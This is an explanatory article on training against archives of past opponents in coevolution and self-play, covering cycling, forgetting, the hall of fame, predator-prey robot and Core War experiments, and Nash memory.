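# Training against an archive of past opponents: from coevolutionary algorithms to self-play and red-team training

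## Why adversaries trained against each other go in circles

Competitive coevolution and self-play train a program for a task that has no fixed measure of quality. The program competes against opponents that are also learning, and its score is how well it does against them. In coevolution, the learner is a population of candidates. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly copies the better ones and alters the copies at random. A candidate's fitness (the score that decides whether the algorithm copies it) depends on opponents that are also evolving. In self-play, an agent, now usually a neural network, trains against itself, saved copies of itself or a partner that learns alongside it. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) lists applications of coevolution that range from backgammon, poker and StarCraft II to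 cybersecurity and the detection of tax evasion.

Training two learners against each other is appealing because the task gets harder as they improve, and nobody has to write the harder tasks. But each learner can keep beating the other's latest version indefinitely and end up no stronger than it was near the start. The usual remedy is to test or train new candidates against an archive, which is a stored set of past opponents that are no longer updated. Researchers first built archives for evolved populations. Large neural networks now train against similar collections, but they learn differently, and it is not obvious that the remedy carries over.

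### A score without a yardstick

A rising score on a fixed test means improvement. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a chapter in the *Handbook of Natural Computing*, traces much of the difficulty of coevolution to the lack of such a test. If a population of predators evolves alongside a population of prey and the capture rate stays flat for a thousand generations, both populations may have stagnated, improved at the same pace, or cycled through the same few tricks. Biologists speak of the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. Leigh Van Valen used the image in 1973 to explain why species in a given group go extinct at a constant rate.

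In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) evolved simulated predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations, using an algorithm that discards changes that help only against the current opponents. The predators' score against their contemporaries drifted down over the run because the prey improved more than they did. The final predators scored about 0.25 (out of 1) against the prey of their own time, but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. In a control run without the filter, robots after 150,000 generations did no better against opponents from much earlier generations than against current ones. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, call plots of such relative scores over time "effectively meaningless".

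### The circle, with numbers

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest game in which a learner playing against a copy of itself can go in circles. The game is intransitive because paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but scissors beats paper. Suppose the learner always switches to the best response, the strategy that scores highest against its current opponent. It moves from rock to paper, from paper to scissors, and from scissors back to rock. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, each switch gains a full point against the latest opponent, but after three switches the learner is back at its starting strategy.

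Training does not go in circles in a transitive game, where each player has a rating and the higher rating wins. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that in such a game, a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. Plain self-play relies on this assumption. The paper also proves that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and adds that few games are purely one or the other, so a learner may improve and go in circles at the same time.

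Cartlidge and Bullock observed this cycling when they evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players against each other. Each player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move. At generation 120, the best player in population B always chose paper. Within five generations, scissors dominated among the best players in population A. B then converged on rock, A switched to paper by generation 140, B switched to scissors around 150, and A switched to rock. By about generation 165, B was back at paper. Players could have mixed the three moves equally, which no opponent can exploit. The populations kept moving past that strategy because whenever one favored a move, the other was rewarded for favoring the move that beats it.

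Now suppose the learner has an archive of 5 rocks, 3 papers and 2 scissors, and each new candidate plays all ten. Paper beats five and loses to two, so it averages +0.3. Rock beats two and loses to three, so it averages −0.1. Scissors beats three and loses to five, so it averages −0.2. Paper has the highest average, and adding it makes the archive a little more balanced. The table shows the additions that follow. When moves tie for the highest average, the learner switches to the one it was not already adding.

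| Archive (rock, paper, scissors) | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Next additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2 | −0.10 | +0.30 | −0.20 | paper |
| 5, 4, 2 | −0.18 | +0.27 | −0.09 | paper |
| 5, 8, 2 | −0.40 | +0.20 | +0.20 | scissors |
| 5, 8, 11 | +0.13 | −0.25 | +0.13 | rock |
| 14, 8, 11 | +0.09 | +0.09 | −0.18 | paper |

The archive does not become more balanced at every step, because paper entries keep accumulating until there are eight. But the most any move can score against an archive of *n* entries is 3/*n*, which falls from 0.3 at ten entries to 0.05 at sixty. The archive approaches one third of each move. That mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, possibly randomised, from which no player gains by deviating alone.

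The additions to the archive still cycle from papers to scissors to rocks and back to papers, but the archive's overall mixture settles. An algorithm that returns a random draw from the archive therefore returns something close to the equilibrium, while one that returns its latest candidate will return pure rock, pure paper or pure scissors, each of which some opponent beats every time. Game theorists call this way of training against the archive fictitious play. *InnateCoder* (2025), a paper on agents whose strategies are programs, contrasts it with iterated best response, which answers only the latest opponent.

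### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Cycling means returning to strategies abandoned earlier, while improving only against the current opponent. Forgetting means losing the ability to beat an opponent the player could beat before. The two often occur together, since a player that switches from rock to paper can no longer beat scissors. But a learner can also forget a skill in a game without cycles, because nothing in its current training exercises it. In that case, keeping old opponents in training may be enough to fix the problem. It is not enough in rock-paper-scissors, where every move loses to another, so the algorithm must also be able to represent and return a mixture of moves.

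A third fault, disengagement, occurs when one side becomes so strong that the other gets no useful learning signal. Some papers call this detachment or loss of gradient. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, ran into it with evolved virtual creatures. Their algorithm removed any individual that had lost a set number of contests. Once every member of one population could beat every member of the other, all the losers had identical records, and selection among them became random. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), intransitivity in the problem makes cycling more likely, while an asymmetry that favours one population makes disengagement more likely.

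Gradient-trained learners can have the same problem. In the Elo model, used for chess ratings, the probability *P* of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings, and its slope is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). That product is 0.25 for equally matched players, but only 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth as much, for a player that wins 99% of its games. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that training against a much weaker opponent yields almost no learning signal.

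In this situation, the old, weak opponents in an archive can give the losing side someone it can beat, but the winning side is already sure to beat them. The remedies that Miconi and Channon survey change how opponents are chosen, either by penalising those that are too effective or by preferring those that separate good candidates from bad. Their own remedy instead compares two members of the same population by their scores against a common opponent. The one with the better score wins, so a narrow defeat counts for more than a crushing one. This method needs graded scores, because two beaten candidates can't be ranked if only wins and losses are recorded.

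### Four uses for an archive

The simplest use of stored opponents is to measure progress. After a run, the researcher plays every saved version of one side against every saved version of the other and records the results in a cross-play matrix. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a form of this in the 1990s, in which each generation's best individual meets only opponents from its own and earlier generations. When the results are plotted as shading, steady progress should in theory produce a smooth gradient and cycling should produce diagonal stripes. Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 such plots in the literature, of which 8 showed progress, 4 showed none, and 10 were an irregular patchwork. None had the regular stripes. They then produced a patchwork from populations that were cycling irregularly, and another from populations that drifted at random without selection. Researchers therefore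 need other evidence to interpret these plots. Measurement alone also cannot stop cycling, because the results are not used in training.

For that, the stored opponents have to be used, most often as training opponents, as in the hall of fame, an archive of the champions of all previous generations. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) reduces any self-play scheme to two rules. One decides which versions of the agent enter and leave the store, and the other decides which stored versions the agent plays in its next game. Ordinary self-play against the latest version is the special case in which the store holds only that version.

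A stricter method uses the archive as a gate. The algorithm proposes a change as usual but keeps it only if the changed candidate passes a test against stored opponents. Suppose the rule in rock-paper-scissors is that no candidate may lose to an opponent its parent could beat. Paper then cannot replace rock, because rock beats scissors and paper loses to it, so the circle stops at once. The rule prevents regress, but a player restricted to pure moves then stays on rock and never improves.

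Lastly, an archive can supply parents. If a population has lost a useful strategy, the algorithm can return a stored copy to the candidates that breed. This restores the strategy directly, whereas training against old opponents only creates pressure to rediscover it.

### Better than whom?

Training against an archive favours candidates that beat the opponents in that archive, which may not be the opponents that matter. Miconi and Channon therefore distinguish between local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against opponents from earlier in the same run) and global progress (against opponents in general). Because nobody can test against every possible opponent, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025), in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, estimate global progress by testing candidates against opponents from independent runs, which the candidates never met in training.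 They treat success against later generations of the same run as a further indication of global progress.

A strategy can go undefeated against an archive and still lose to a new opponent. If the archive contains rocks and papers but no scissors, always playing paper never loses until it meets the first scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues make the general point that an agent that looks dominated may belong to a cycle of which the population so far contains only a part. Miconi and Channon worry that large archives lead to what they call "ossification". After a thousand generations, the current opponent is one entry among a thousand, so most of the selection pressure comes from a fixed past, and candidates become fitted to the history of one particular run.

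A solution concept defines what the search should find. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2007) names three main ones, which give different answers in rock-paper-scissors. If the goal is the highest average score, the answer depends on the opponents, and against the archive of 5, 3 and 2 it is paper. If the goal is a Nash equilibrium, the answer is to play all three moves equally often, which no opponent can beat on average but which averages zero even against an opponent that always plays rock. A Pareto-optimal set treats each opponent as a separate objective and keeps every candidate unless another does at least as well against all opponents and better against at least one. Rock, paper and scissors all qualify, since each beats a move that the other two do not.

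These goals need different archives. Yo and de Jong report that each of the three has an archive method that guarantees steadily improving approximations, provided the search keeps submitting sufficiently diverse candidates. No theorem bounded how long the improvement would take. Simione and Nolfi prefer the average score for practical reasons, because an equilibrium strategy need not perform well and Pareto methods can require more objectives than a search can handle. Judging an equilibrium-seeking archive by its average score, or an average-score archive by how close it comes to equilibrium, can easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

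### Genomes and weights

Any method that finds a better response can provide the improving step, and Balduzzi and colleagues allow gradients, reinforcement learning or evolution. But an archive affects these learners differently.

An evolutionary algorithm varies genomes, the encodings of its candidates, and selects by score, without using any information about why some candidates did better. A population can hold a rock specialist and a paper specialist at the same time, and a genome that escapes mutation passes unchanged into the next generation. Whether such a population forgets depends on the balance between mutation and selection. Benford and Lehre derive how strong mutation can be, for a given method of selection, before a population that has found an equilibrium loses it. Below that threshold, a large enough population keeps the equilibrium for a time that grows exponentially with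 its size.

Gradient training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its score. The network uses the same weights against every opponent, so an update that improves its play against one can worsen its play against another. Each update overwrites the old weights, so earlier versions are lost unless someone saves copies, called snapshots. A snapshot pool is an archive of these copies.

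In one game from the paper by Balduzzi and colleagues, following the gradient leads an agent round the centre of a disc. Each agent is a point on the disc, and agent (*v*₁, *v*₂) scores *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁ against agent (*w*₁, *w*₂). The centre draws with every agent and is the equilibrium. Against a frozen copy of itself, an agent's direction of steepest improvement is (*v*₂, −*v*₁), which is at right angles to the line from the centre and so never points inward. Suppose an agent starts at (1, 0), well inside a large disc, and moves each time by a tenth of that gradient. Each new version beats the one before it. After 63 steps the agent has gone round once and is about 37% farther from the centre than when it began. It beats its 31 most recent snapshots but loses to the 32 before those.

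Learners trained with gradients also go in circles in practice. Hernandez and colleagues combined several self-play schemes with PPO, a widely used gradient-based reinforcement learning algorithm, and saw policies change cyclically under some of them in a simple environment. Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues (2018) write in *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs* that generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, often oscillate without reaching an equilibrium. They match the failures of these networks one by one with failures described earlier in the evolutionary literature, including disengagement.

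Evolutionary selection and gradient training can both go in circles, which is some reason to expect the same remedy to help both, though not a conclusive one. Selection already accepts or rejects whole candidates, so it can test new candidates against an archive or draw parents from it without changing its basic loop. Gradient training normally keeps every update. It uses stored opponents as training data, so the gradients they produce are averaged and may cancel, and restoring an old snapshot discards whatever the network has learned since.

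Forgetting also varies with the kind of training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned language models on new tasks and found that reinforcement learning damaged older abilities less than training on example answers did, though both methods use gradients. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, report forgetting in models trained with evolution strategies. Neither paper involves opponents, but together they suggest that whether a model was evolved or trained with gradients is a weaker guide to how much it forgets than one might think. Some methods also combine features of both. The evolution strategy that Nolfi and Pagliuca used for their robots makes 40 slightly altered copies of one parent, estimates a gradient from their scores and moves the parent along it. Nolfi and Pagliuca think that its momentum,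 the tendency to keep moving in earlier directions, helps preserve what worked against past opponents. If so, momentum stabilises training independently of any archive, and an experiment testing whether a remedy designed for selection also stabilises gradient training has to hold momentum constant.

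## Hall of fame: robots and Core War programs tested against past champions

In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed the hall of fame, which is about as simple as an archive can be, since it keeps every past champion and discards none. They tried it on Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from piles, and on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, explains that they called the candidates under evaluation hosts and the opponents parasites. In those terms, a generation runs as follows:

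1. Each host plays parasites from the current generation.
2. Each host also plays past champions from the parasites' hall of fame, either all of them or a random sample.
3. The algorithm turns the results into fitness scores and breeds the next generation from the fitter hosts.
4. It copies the best host into the hosts' own hall of fame.
5. The two sides swap roles and repeat the steps.

Evolutionary algorithms already used elitism, which copies the best individuals unchanged into the next generation so that they can keep breeding. *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, by Nolfi and Floreano, quotes a passage in which Rosin and Belew distinguish saving individuals for breeding from saving them for testing. Rosin and Belew present the hall of fame as elitism extended in time, for testing only, so an old champion stays available as an opponent indefinitely but has no further offspring.

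Rosin and Belew combined the archive with two other techniques. Competitive fitness sharing makes each parasite worth one point, split equally among the hosts that beat it. If nine hosts beat a parasite, each gets a ninth of a point, but a host that is the only one to beat a parasite gets the whole point. A host with a rare skill can therefore survive even if it wins few games. Shared sampling reduces the number of games by testing against only a sample of opponents. It first picks the individual that beat the most opponents in the last generation, then adds individuals that can beat the opponents that the first one lost to.

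The robot experiments below leave out step 1 and draw all opponents at random from the hall of fame. This matters more the longer a run lasts. If each candidate meets ten opponents from a hall of *t* champions, an average of 100/*t* of them come from the latest ten generations, which is five at generation 20 and one at generation 100. Once the hall holds 25,000 champions, only about one candidate in 250 meets any opponent that recent. Miconi and Channon had this dilution in mind when they warned of ossification.

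### Reading a run

The plots that Cliff and Miller introduced cover only half of the cross-play matrix. Nolfi and Floreano fill in the other half with a "master tournament", in which the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent of every generation, including later ones.

The results form a matrix with a row for each generation of predators and a column for each generation of prey. Going down a column compares successive predators against the same prey. Improvement against past prey is historical progress. Improvement against prey that had not yet evolved is only a hint of global progress, because those prey descend from prey that the predators trained on. In an ideal arms race, the robot from the later generation would win every match, so predators would win throughout one half of the matrix and prey throughout the other. If the two halves look alike, later robots have no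 advantage over earlier ones.

The full tournament makes it possible to detect cycling. If champions cycle perfectly, as in rock-paper-scissors, each new one beats its predecessor, so its current score always looks good. But over the whole tournament it wins a third of its matches, draws a third and loses a third, like every champion before it.

A different test, the cross-test, compares two algorithms. Robots from algorithm 1 play opponents from both algorithms, and if they score higher against those from algorithm 2, then algorithm 2 has produced the weaker opponents. The result is easy to misread because when predators play prey from both algorithms, their scores measure the quality of the prey, not of the predators.

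Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, worked with neural networks that gain structure as they evolve, and tracked their progress with a dominance tournament. The tournament keeps a list that starts with the first generation's champion, and a later champion joins only if it beats every strategy already on the list. In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with rock can add paper. Scissors then can't join because it loses to rock, and no other move beats both, so the list stops at two entries no matter how long the population keeps cycling through the moves. A champion plays only the strategies on the list, which takes far fewer games than a master tournament. Strategies on the list can't form a cycle with each other, but one may still lose to a champion that never qualified.

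### Robots that kept changing tactics

Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, published in 1998, used simulated versions of a small wheeled robot called Khepera. A predator and a prey started on opposite sides of a 47-centimetre square arena. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view. The prey could move twice as fast but had only infrared sensors, with a range of three or four centimetres and gaps in coverage towards its rear. The predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 motor updates; otherwise the prey scored 1. Each population had 100 robots and evolved for 100 generations. In each generation, the best 20 robots produced five mutated copies each. The researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

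In the basic version, performance against all generations did not rise on average, and individual runs had periods of improvement followed by sudden drops. This happened because both populations kept cycling through the same tactics. Predators alternated between chasing the prey and waiting for it to come close, while prey alternated between sitting still near a wall and driving around fast. Predators that chased could catch prey that sat still, but fast prey outran them. Predators that waited could catch fast prey, which sooner or later came within reach, but never caught prey that sat still.

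In this basic version, each robot played the champions of the ten preceding generations, so it did train against a short archive, although Simione and Nolfi later described the version as not using one. In the best run, prey adopted fast driving at generation 21, gave it up after 15 generations, and returned to it at generations 58 and 98. Predators adopted waiting at generation 10, gave it up after 28 generations, and returned to it at generation 57. Each tactic was therefore absent for about twenty generations, twice the length of the archive. Ten generations after the prey stopped driving fast, predators no longer had any fast champion to train against. Once a population loses its answer to a tactic, its opponents benefit from using that tactic again. Miconi and Channon also criticise short archives because champions from neighbouring generations tend to resemble each other once evolution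 slows down.

The hall-of-fame version differed only in that the algorithm drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations. The robots improved steadily and ended up near the maximum score in the master tournament. They used the same kinds of tactics as before, but kept them for longer and refined them. Even in the best run, though, prey went through two periods of losing to most predators from a few generations earlier.

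Robots trained with a hall of fame also did better in cross-tests, but by a smaller margin than in the master tournament and with large differences between repetitions. The smaller margin is to be expected, because the master tournament uses the same champions from which the hall of fame draws its training opponents, so it largely tests these robots on their training data. The cross-test uses robots from other runs.

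### When the prey could see

Nolfi and Floreano then gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view. Both populations improved over the generations with only the ten latest champions as opponents, so a full archive was unnecessary. The new prey could see the predator coming and refine its escape, whereas the earlier prey could respond to a good predator only by switching tactics.

Adding the hall of fame raised scores in the master tournament further, especially for the prey. But three of the four cross-tests now went against it. Basic predators, basic prey and hall-of-fame prey all beat hall-of-fame opponents more easily than basic ones. Only hall-of-fame predators had more trouble with hall-of-fame opponents. Results again varied a lot between repetitions, so this is only a tendency. Still, it means that a full archive can improve robots' results against their own run's past opponents while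 making them slightly worse against unfamiliar ones.

The full archive helped when the prey were nearly blind and the populations cycled. When the prey had a camera, cycling was already less of a problem, and the archive still diverted selection from current opponents to old ones. Simione and Nolfi's summary of this finding, that hall-of-fame robots were less effective, is true only for prey with a camera. Nolfi and Floreano expected the archive to do more harm in longer runs, since the share of old opponents keeps growing. Their runs stopped at 100 generations, when on average one opponent in ten was still recent.

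They also tested how hard the champions were to beat by evolving a fresh population against one champion at a time. The champions were the best robots from all these experiments, including the ones that used a hall of fame. Within 100 generations, the new robots reached optimal or nearly optimal scores in every case. So even champions that did well against past opponents had weaknesses that a specialist could find.

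Evolving new predators against a fixed prey usually failed in another arena, which had 13 obstacles and robots with lamps and light sensors instead of cameras. In eight of ten attempts, the new predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. When predators evolved alongside such prey, the best predators caught the best prey at least 25% of the time in nine of ten runs. But the failure is weak evidence of how good the fixed prey were, because the first predators almost never caught them, so all scored zero and selection had no differences to act on. Starting against weaker prey, as happens automatically in coevolution, would have let some predators score higher than others.

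Nolfi and Floreano draw a more radical conclusion from the specialists. They argue that if no single tactic beats all the others, the best a population can do may be to switch to whatever works against the current opponent, in which case cycling is not a failure. A robot that recognises its opponent's tactic and changes its own during the match would help. Their argument is about the solution concept. A hall of fame favours the tactic with the highest average score against past champions, but if no tactic in the game beats all the others, more testing cannot produce one that does.

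### Filtering on opponents left out of training

Machine-learning researchers detect overfitting by testing a model on data held out of training. Simione and Nolfi apply the same idea to opponents. Their Generalist algorithm maintains 80 predators and 80 prey and improves one side at a time, in phases of 100 generations.

At the start of a phase, the algorithm groups the 80 opponents by which candidates do well against them. It joins similar opponents into pairs, then fours, then ten groups of eight, and takes the fittest from each group as a training opponent. For each training opponent, it picks the candidate that does best against it. Each of these ten candidates then produces one mutated copy per generation, which replaces its parent if it scores at least as well against the ten training opponents.

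At the end of the phase, the ten evolved candidates join the 80 originals, all 90 play all 80 opponents, and the best 80 survive. A candidate that has improved against its ten training opponents but become worse against the other 70 is likely to drop out. In this ranking, points scored against stronger opponents count for more, an idea Simione and Nolfi take from Rosin and Belew. After 500 generations, evolution switches to the other side.

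They compared this with two controls, running each version five times for 150,000 generations. The first control kept the filter but chose the training opponents by average fitness alone and ranked candidates by their unweighted average. The second was plain coevolution, in which all candidates trained against all 80 opponents, leaving none for a filter.

Plain coevolution made neither historical nor global progress, although its candidates met eight times as many training opponents. Both versions with a filter made both kinds of progress. Tested against prey from the final generation, the full algorithm's predators improved until about generation 80,000, and its prey improved until about generation 120,000. In the simplified version, predators improved until about generation 90,000 and prey until about generation 110,000. The full algorithm produced harder opponents in cross-tests, so choosing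 varied training opponents helped, but the filter accounted for most of the difference between progress and no progress.

The robots' behaviour also became more complicated. Simione and Nolfi measured how much a robot's forward speed and turning speed changed from moment to moment. In the full algorithm, generations whose speeds changed more also scored higher against final opponents, with correlations of 0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey. With plain coevolution, the correlation was close to zero.

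The Generalist algorithm doesn't store past opponents separately, but an individual stays among the 80 until others outrank it, so an old strategy that still works can survive for many phases and serve as an opponent throughout. Miconi and Channon designed their own algorithm around the idea that a population acts as its own archive if it removes only its failures. The plain version, where every candidate is under constant pressure to fit the same 80 opponents, probably retains less of this variety.

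Simione and Nolfi did not test a hall of fame alongside these three versions, so their experiment shows that a filter can do what people usually expect of an archive, but not which of the two works better.

### Three archives and a filter

Nolfi and Pagliuca made that comparison in 2025, with larger networks and much longer runs. Their simulated predators and prey moved in an arena three metres square. A predator's score was the fraction of the match left when it caught the prey, and the prey's score was 1 minus that fraction. Each of the four algorithms ran ten times, for 75 billion simulation steps per run.

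The Archive algorithm keeps a hall of fame and draws ten opponents from it at random. Maxsolve* adapts an earlier method, MaxSolve, and limits the archive to 25,000 entries. When the archive is full, the algorithm removes a champion whose average results across the stages of the run never exceed those of some other champion. Archive* evolves ten separate lineages on each side, which all add champions to a shared archive and draw opponents from it. The fourth algorithm is a version of the Generalist that filters every 20 generations.

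At the end, Nolfi and Pagliuca picked the best predator and the best prey from each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey. The table gives the average scores.

| Algorithm | Lineages per side | Archive | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | all champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | 1 | up to 25,000 champions | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 10 | all champions, shared | 0.415 | 0.613 |
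| Generalist | 80 | none | 0.572 | 0.720 |

The Generalist beat each of the other three by a statistically significant margin, for both predators and prey. Archive* also beat Archive, while Maxsolve* and Archive did not differ significantly. So filling a large archive from several lineages improved results, while removing redundant champions from it made little difference. Champions from the same lineage may share most of their behavior even when they are thousands of generations apart.

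All four algorithms made progress over the whole run, but the three with archives also had periods of decline. Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten stages and tested the final robots against opponents from each. With the Generalist, the final robots did better the earlier the stage their opponents came from, all the way back to the first. With Archive and Maxsolve*, this trend held only over the last four stages, even though Archive still kept every champion from the earlier ones.

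Even the winners had weaknesses. Two Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against all but one of the 30 prey from the other algorithms. Another was good in general but began to spin harmlessly on the spot when a particular prey moved back and forth in front of it.

### Gradients without backpropagation

These robots were also trained with the evolution strategy mentioned earlier, which estimates a gradient from 40 altered copies of a parent. If the parent's network weights are θ, each copy has weights θ + 0.02ε, where ε is a different random vector for each copy. If *F* is a copy's average score over ten matches, the simplest estimate of the gradient is the average of *F*ε over the copies, divided by 0.02. When copies with a larger value of some weight tend to score better, the estimate for that weight is positive and the algorithm increases it.

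The Adam optimiser then makes the step, using a running average of recent gradients as momentum. With the usual setting, the average keeps 90% of its old value each generation and adds 10% of the new gradient. A gradient from ten generations ago therefore counts 35% as much as the current one (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and one from 50 generations ago counts 0.5% as much. Momentum may act as a memory over a few dozen generations, but it cannot replace an archive that spans tens of thousands. All four algorithms used the same optimiser, so momentum does not explain the differences between them.

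The version called Archive resembles a common way of training game-playing networks, in which each side has one network, updated by gradient, that trains against random snapshots of its rival. It came last, which is a reason for caution about large archives filled by a single learner, but does not show that the archive was useless or harmful. Showing that would require a fifth version with one lineage, the same optimiser and only current opponents. The Generalist cannot serve as that comparison because, although it trains against the current population, it also has 80 lineages, a filter, and its own way of selecting opponents.

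The 2019 experiment does not settle whether the archive is better than plain coevolution, because the Generalist beat plain coevolution in that experiment and the archive in this one. The two experiments also used different optimisers, and the 2019 one had no momentum.

Archive and Archive* are the most alike, because both store every champion and draw opponents in the same way. But the ten lineages in Archive* affect both the variety of the archive and the number of candidates for champion, because Nolfi and Pagliuca chose each run's champion from the best robots of its last 40 generations. Part of the advantage of Archive* may come from having more candidates.

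### Core War with a longer or shorter history

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment that changes only how far back the opponents go. It uses Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each, and the last one running wins. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its rivals' instructions and make them crash.

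In each round, Kumar and colleagues' algorithm searches for a new warrior that does well in a battle against the champions of the previous *K* rounds. The best one becomes the next champion, and old champions never change. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes new warriors and proposes changes to existing ones, and the algorithm keeps the changes that work. To preserve variety, it sorts candidates into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and each candidate competes for a place only with others in its cell. When the researchers reduced the grid to a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, most noticeably in later rounds.

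The first experiments were single rounds of evolution, each against one of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of these human warriors, at least one evolved program could win or draw. But the average evolved program managed this against only 27.9% of them. As with the robots that evolved against one fixed champion, beating a particular opponent was much easier than being good at the game in general.

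The main experiment compared several values of *K*. It consisted of 96 runs of many rounds, and each run started against a different human warrior. Kumar and colleagues measured cycling by counting sets of three champions that beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors. Raising *K* from 1 to 10 cut the number of these sets by 77%. This is direct evidence that a longer archive reduces cycling, and it comes from far more runs than the robot experiments had.

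The effect on general ability is less clear. Kumar and colleagues played each champion against 317 human-written warriors and recorded the share that it beat or drew with. That share rose over the rounds for every value of *K*, including 1, and reached about 85% for one of the better warriors. So warriors that trained only against the latest champion still improved against programs they had never met, even though they cycled much more often. This can happen in a game with both a transitive and a cyclic part, so counting cycles is a poor substitute for testing against outsiders.

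*K* affects how crowded a battle is as well as how much history it includes. All the opponents in a round fight in the same battle, so there are two warriors in memory with *K* = 1 and up to eleven with *K* = 10. A crowded memory may reward different skills from a duel, such as starting many processes so that no single hit is fatal. Playing the same ten champions one at a time would separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of crowding.

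As the history grows, each new champion also makes up a smaller part of the opposition, as in a hall of fame. Kumar and colleagues therefore expected the warriors' behaviour to change more slowly in later rounds, and it did. Unexpectedly, champions from different runs came to have more similar patterns of wins and losses against the human warriors, while their source code remained as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many runs, but it suggests that these archives did not simply tie each run to its own history, which is what Miconi and Channon feared.

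These results concern evolved programs, which are stored as text files that later rounds cannot change. The language model's weights also stayed fixed throughout, so the forgetting that occurs when training overwrites a network's weights could not arise.

Even with *K* = 1, the search used an archive, because Kumar and colleagues seeded the grid with all earlier champions as starting points for each round. A warrior from round 2 might no longer be an opponent in round 9, but the language model could still improve its code. Seeding with past champions is optional in their method, so a run with *K* = 1 and newly written starting programs would show how much of the rise in general ability depends on the seeding.

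## Nash memory: keeping a weighted mixture of past strategies

A hall of fame treats all past champions alike, even those that are now easy to beat. It also doesn't specify which champion to use once the run ends, and in rock-paper-scissors any single choice loses to some opponent. In 2003 Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack proposed Nash memory, an archive that addresses both problems by giving each stored strategy a probability. The probabilities form a Nash equilibrium of a smaller game in which players may use only the stored strategies. New candidates have to beat this mixture, and the search returns it at the end.

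### One update

As Wang explains in *Turing Learning with Nash Memory* (2017), the original algorithm is for symmetric zero-sum games, in which both players choose from the same strategies and one player's gain is the other's loss. The memory has two parts. The active set holds the strategies that the mixture plays with a probability above zero, which game theorists call its support. The reserve has a maximum size and holds strategies that the mixture does not play at the moment but may need again. An update runs as follows:

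1. A search method, usually an evolutionary algorithm, proposes new strategies.
2. Each newcomer plays the active strategies, and the algorithm averages its scores using the mixture's probabilities. Newcomers that average above zero pass.
3. The algorithm pools the successful newcomers with the active set and the reserve, and records how each strategy in the pool scores against each other one.
4. A linear program (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) calculates new probabilities for the whole pool.
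5. Strategies with a probability above zero become the new active set, and the rest go into the reserve. If the reserve is too full, the algorithm discards some of them, for example at random or starting with those that the mixture has used least.

If strategy *i* scores *E*(*i*, *j*) against strategy *j*, the linear program finds probabilities *x*ᵢ that add up to 1 and make the sum of *x*ᵢ*E*(*i*, *j*) at least zero for every *j* in the pool, so that the mixture doesn't lose on average to any strategy in the pool. A solution always exists because neither player has an advantage in a symmetric game.

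Suppose the memory contains rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the mixture is pure paper, and rock is in the reserve. The search then proposes scissors, which passes the test because it scores +1 against paper. If the new mixture plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, it scores *p* − *s* against rock, *s* − *r* against paper and *r* − *p* against scissors. None of these scores may be negative, so *p* ≥ *s* ≥ *r* ≥ *p*, and all three probabilities must be one third. This single update finds the equilibrium, whereas an archive of equally weighted copies needs dozens of additions to get close to it.

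Rock would have failed the test as a newcomer because it loses to paper. It returns to the mixture only because it was still in the reserve.

### How far the ratchet holds

Ficici and Pollack compared their memory to a ratchet because the mixture gets steadily closer to equilibrium as the search goes on. No stored strategy can beat the current mixture, so any strategy that does must be new to the memory. If the algorithm never discards anything, each such addition enlarges the set of strategies that the mixture is sure not to lose to. A finite game eventually runs out of new strategies that can beat the mixture, and the mixture is then an equilibrium of the whole game.

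The guarantee covers only strategies that the search has already found. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2018) points out that a mixture's worst result against all possible opponents can still deteriorate, because an opponent that the search hasn't found may beat it badly. Consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which scissors wins five points against paper and every other win is worth one. When the memory moves from rock to paper, it becomes secure against both moves it knows, but its worst possible loss rises from one point to five and stays there until the search finds scissors.

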